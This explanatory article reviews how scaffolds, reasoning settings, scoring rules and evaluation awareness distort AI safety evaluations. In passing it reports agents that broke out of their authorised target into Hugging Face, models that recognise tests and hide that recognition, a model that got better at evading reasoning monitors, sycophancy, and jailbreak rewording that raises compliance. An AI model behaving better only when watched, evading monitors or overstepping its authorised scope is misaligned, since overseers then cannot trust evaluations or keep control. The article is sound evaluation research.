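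Scoring rules can produce false findings. Gringras compared the judge with a keyword search for refusals on the same responses, and found that the keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Gringras also cites *Fake Alignment* (2023), which had earlier found a substantial gap in scores between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety questions. *Fake Alignment* attributed the gap to mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training doesn't extend to every kind of prompt the model can handle. Having to find the right letter in the multiple-choice version could also contribute, but score gaps alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

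### What happens inside a scaffold

A *scaffold* is a program that wraps a model, for example by giving it tools or splitting a task among several calls. For the main study, Gringras tested six models, in their February 2026 versions, on four sets of safety questions and analysed 60,112 responses. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
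- **Multi-agent** has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, after which the first copy may revise it.
- **Map-reduce** has the model split the question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate call and combine the results.

Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop from direct answers to map-reduce means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The drop was 5.6 points without Opus 4.6, which Gringras had also used to build the test software.

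The map-reduce scaffold changes the question as well as the number of calls. In a sample of 150 runs, multiple-choice options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step but in at most five of the inputs at any worker position. The workers mostly answered open-ended questions, and a final call had to convert their answers back into an option letter.

To test whether the missing options mattered, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt and measured how much of the loss this recovered:

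recovery = (score with options restored − map-reduce score) / (direct score − map-reduce score).

Opus scored 189 out of 200 directly, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so restoring the options recovered (186 − 157) / (189 − 157) = 91% of the lost points.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
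| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For four of the five models, letting the workers see the options reversed much of the apparent loss of safety. The prompts that restored the options also told the workers to consider them, so this instruction might account for some of the recovery. Longer reasoning is a less likely cause of the original loss. When Gringras asked for step-by-step reasoning on 200 similar questions without splitting them up, scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, depending on the model.

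Some models and question types changed much more than the averages did. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the overall score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8. The multi-agent scaffold's overall score was within 1 point of the direct one, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the text clearly gives the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous ones. In a follow-up, prompts that strongly urged a review of bias made models more likely to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer.

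Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single score combining all four sets of questions at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That is too uncertain to support a decision to release a model. The study covers only bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, so the effect of format on tests for scheming or dangerous knowledge could be larger or smaller.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

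Turning a model's reasoning on or off changes less than a scaffold does. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of Qwen3 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, with thinking on and off. Both modes used the same weights and the same limit on response length. A separate model judged whether each final answer gave real help with the request. The last column includes only requests that got a final answer in both modes.

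| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Increase on requests answered in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | 6.2 points |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.2 points |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | 3.2 points |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 points |

Unsafe answers were more common with thinking on at every model size, though the difference for the largest model could be chance (p = 0.0535). When Latif and colleagues counted responses with harmful help in either the reasoning or the answer, the increase rose to between 5.2 and 13.4 points. Part of that is unavoidable, because longer responses have more room for harmful content. But open-weight models show users their reasoning, so harmful help there still reaches them.

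The effect may not hold for larger models or other kinds of risk. In Gringras's test of larger commercial models, step-by-step reasoning had little effect or helped, though the questions were about bias and facts, not harmful requests. *Risky-Bench* (2026) compared four commercial agents with thinking on and off, and found that thinking made some safer and others less safe when attacks came through the user's instructions or the agent's memory.

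These gaps don't show that thinking uses a different safety mechanism. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a short opening part of the reasoning largely determines whether the model will refuse, and later reasoning tends to follow that decision. The model could therefore make much the same early decision with or without thinking, with the opening words of the reasoning changing the outcome in some borderline cases. It is equally possible that the decision at the start of the reasoning differs from the one behind a direct answer. Distinguishing these possibilities would require patching between the two modes.

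Wording affected compliance much more than turning thinking on or off did. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles and measured how often each model complied. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests but 91.5% of those rewritten in the most effective style. Under the most effective style for Qwen3, it complied with 97.9–99.1% of requests with thinking on and 92.6–95.3% with it off. The rates for the most effective styles are worst cases among the styles tested, so they aren't estimates of how often the models would comply in ordinary use.

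### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Evaluators also read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or careful judgement. This method depends on the reasoning being connected to the answer. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to search transcripts from existing safety tests for cases where that connection was missing.

The scanner labels a transcript inconsistent in six situations. The most obvious is a *reversal*, where the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another. Others don't require a contradiction, such as when the answer ignores points the reasoning raised, or when the reasoning is too thin to have led to the answer.

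The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of transcripts across three models and five tests. On a multiple-choice test of whether models recognise stages of their own training, it flagged 26% of transcripts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15% from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 7% from gpt-oss-120b. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% from Gemini and DeepSeek. Santano suggests that some models cut their reasoning short or abandon it when the answer has to be a single letter. But gpt-oss-120b's rate was higher on the open-ended questions, at 10%, and the two tests differ in subject as well as format.

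The numbers could be too low or too high. In a trial on 60 labelled transcripts, the scanner found 71% of the inconsistent ones, so it probably misses cases. It didn't correctly label any of the five in which the reasoning contradicted itself. Google supplies only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which could omit the step that connects it to the answer and make consistent reasoning look inconsistent. The 0% came from a test with only one transcript per model.

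A consistent transcript doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer either, since models can write reasoning that their answers don't depend on. The scanner can rule out some transcripts as evidence of how a model reached its decision, but it can't show that the rest are reliable evidence.

### When the model recognises the test

Even if an evaluation exactly copies a deployment's format, scaffold and reasoning setting, the model may be able to tell that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too favourable.

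Models carry some internal information about whether a prompt suggests a test or ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on pairs of prompts that matched in content and style and differed only in the words suggesting one or the other. In all six models, probes on the best layer distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper argues that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe, but the probe could still be detecting the meaning of the swapped words rather than a broader representation of being tested.

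The strength of this internal signal didn't reliably predict whether a model would mention being tested. The two are connected, though, because steering along the probe's direction changed how often several models mentioned it. A model may have the information that it is being tested without saying so, and counting how often models mention a test will miss those cases.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 35 open models and found that the signal distinguishing tests from real use was clearest in their early to middle layers. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.86, in a model with a billion parameters. Steering with this signal changed the models' behaviour only when it was strong and applied across several layers. If steering at one layer fails to change behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the difference between tests and real use.

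Developers now report related problems in their most capable models. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for when a model reasons about oversight or feedback outside the situation described in the prompt. It warns that training may make this reasoning harder to see in the chain of thought without removing it.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra along with a new test of whether a model stays within its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The test drew on an incident that July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra could be better at respecting limits, at recognising this kind of test, or both.

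Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised the same problem about its own tests of Astra. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" because of the higher evaluation awareness, according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI added, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

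The problem persisted in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Steering could help evaluators find out whether a model's safety score depends on the model recognising the test. If they steer the model towards the "ordinary use" side of a probe that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and misbehaviour in the test rises from 0% to 20%, the original score probably did depend on recognition. They would also have to steer with the same strength along random directions, because strong steering can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to test awareness. If misbehaviour doesn't change, the score may still have depended on recognition, since the probe may have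 found only one of several signals the model uses.

### Which conditions should developers test?

The right reasoning setting for an evaluation depends on the evaluation's purpose. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because that covers most use. It measures capabilities at the highest setting, to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

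Both choices make sense separately, but together they mean that a user can get maximum capability only with a setting that the safety evaluations don't cover. If more reasoning made the model less safe, as it did with the small Qwen3 models, the published results would overstate the safety of the most capable configuration. If it made the model safer, they would understate it. The direction of the effect varies between models, so an evaluator can't correct for it without testing.

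Evaluators may not even know which reasoning setting a model is using. Santano ran tests without specifying how much reasoning the models should do, so each provider's default applied, which was none for GPT-5.4 and high for the other models. Santano noticed that GPT-5.4's reasoning was missing and dropped the model from the results. An evaluator who looked only at the answers could have unknowingly compared a model that was reasoning with one that wasn't.

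Gringras regards testing each scaffold configuration as a minimum requirement. The best argument for this is that the errors were unpredictable. Map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, which nobody could have inferred from the average. The GPT-6.2 Astra tests also support testing each configuration, because SecureBio found the weakness only by testing one that ordinary users never see.

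The number of responses needed grows quickly, however. Gringras used 2,617 questions for each model and configuration. A modest hypothetical plan with four scaffolds, two answer formats, three reasoning settings and five system prompts has 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 configurations. That requires 120 × 2,617 = 314,040 responses for each model, without testing a second language or reworded requests. Customers also build new scaffolds after release, so no developer can list every configuration in advance.

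One response to each prompt may not be enough either. Latif and colleagues twice evaluated the same set of trained models with the same recorded settings and got different rankings. One model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points below it in the other. They then switched to eight responses per prompt. With eight per prompt, the invented plan would need about 2.5 million responses.

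Researchers already skip tests they can't afford. Santano didn't rerun GPT-5.4 with reasoning on because of the cost, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Time can limit testing just as much. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

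Evidence about mechanisms could help evaluators decide which configurations to test most thoroughly. Suppose patching experiments showed that the 120 configurations fall into four groups, and that the internal states behind a refusal transfer well within each group but poorly between groups. An evaluator could run all 2,617 questions on two configurations from each group and spot-check the other 112 with 100 questions each. That would take 8 × 2,617 + 112 × 100 = 32,136 responses, about a tenth of the number needed to run every question on every configuration.

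The spot checks would still be necessary, because configurations that share a mechanism can produce different refusal rates if the signal is stronger in one than in another. The spot checks would also miss rare failures. If a model behaves safely on all 100 questions, its true failure rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is far too high for some of the harms safety evaluations are meant to prevent.

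Sorting the configurations also takes extra work and requires access to the model's internal states, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. Researchers have tested transfer between prompts mostly on small open models and on tasks such as naming capitals, not on refusals inside an agent scaffold. For now, a developer could use internal comparisons to find configurations that need more testing, but not to justify leaving a configuration untested.
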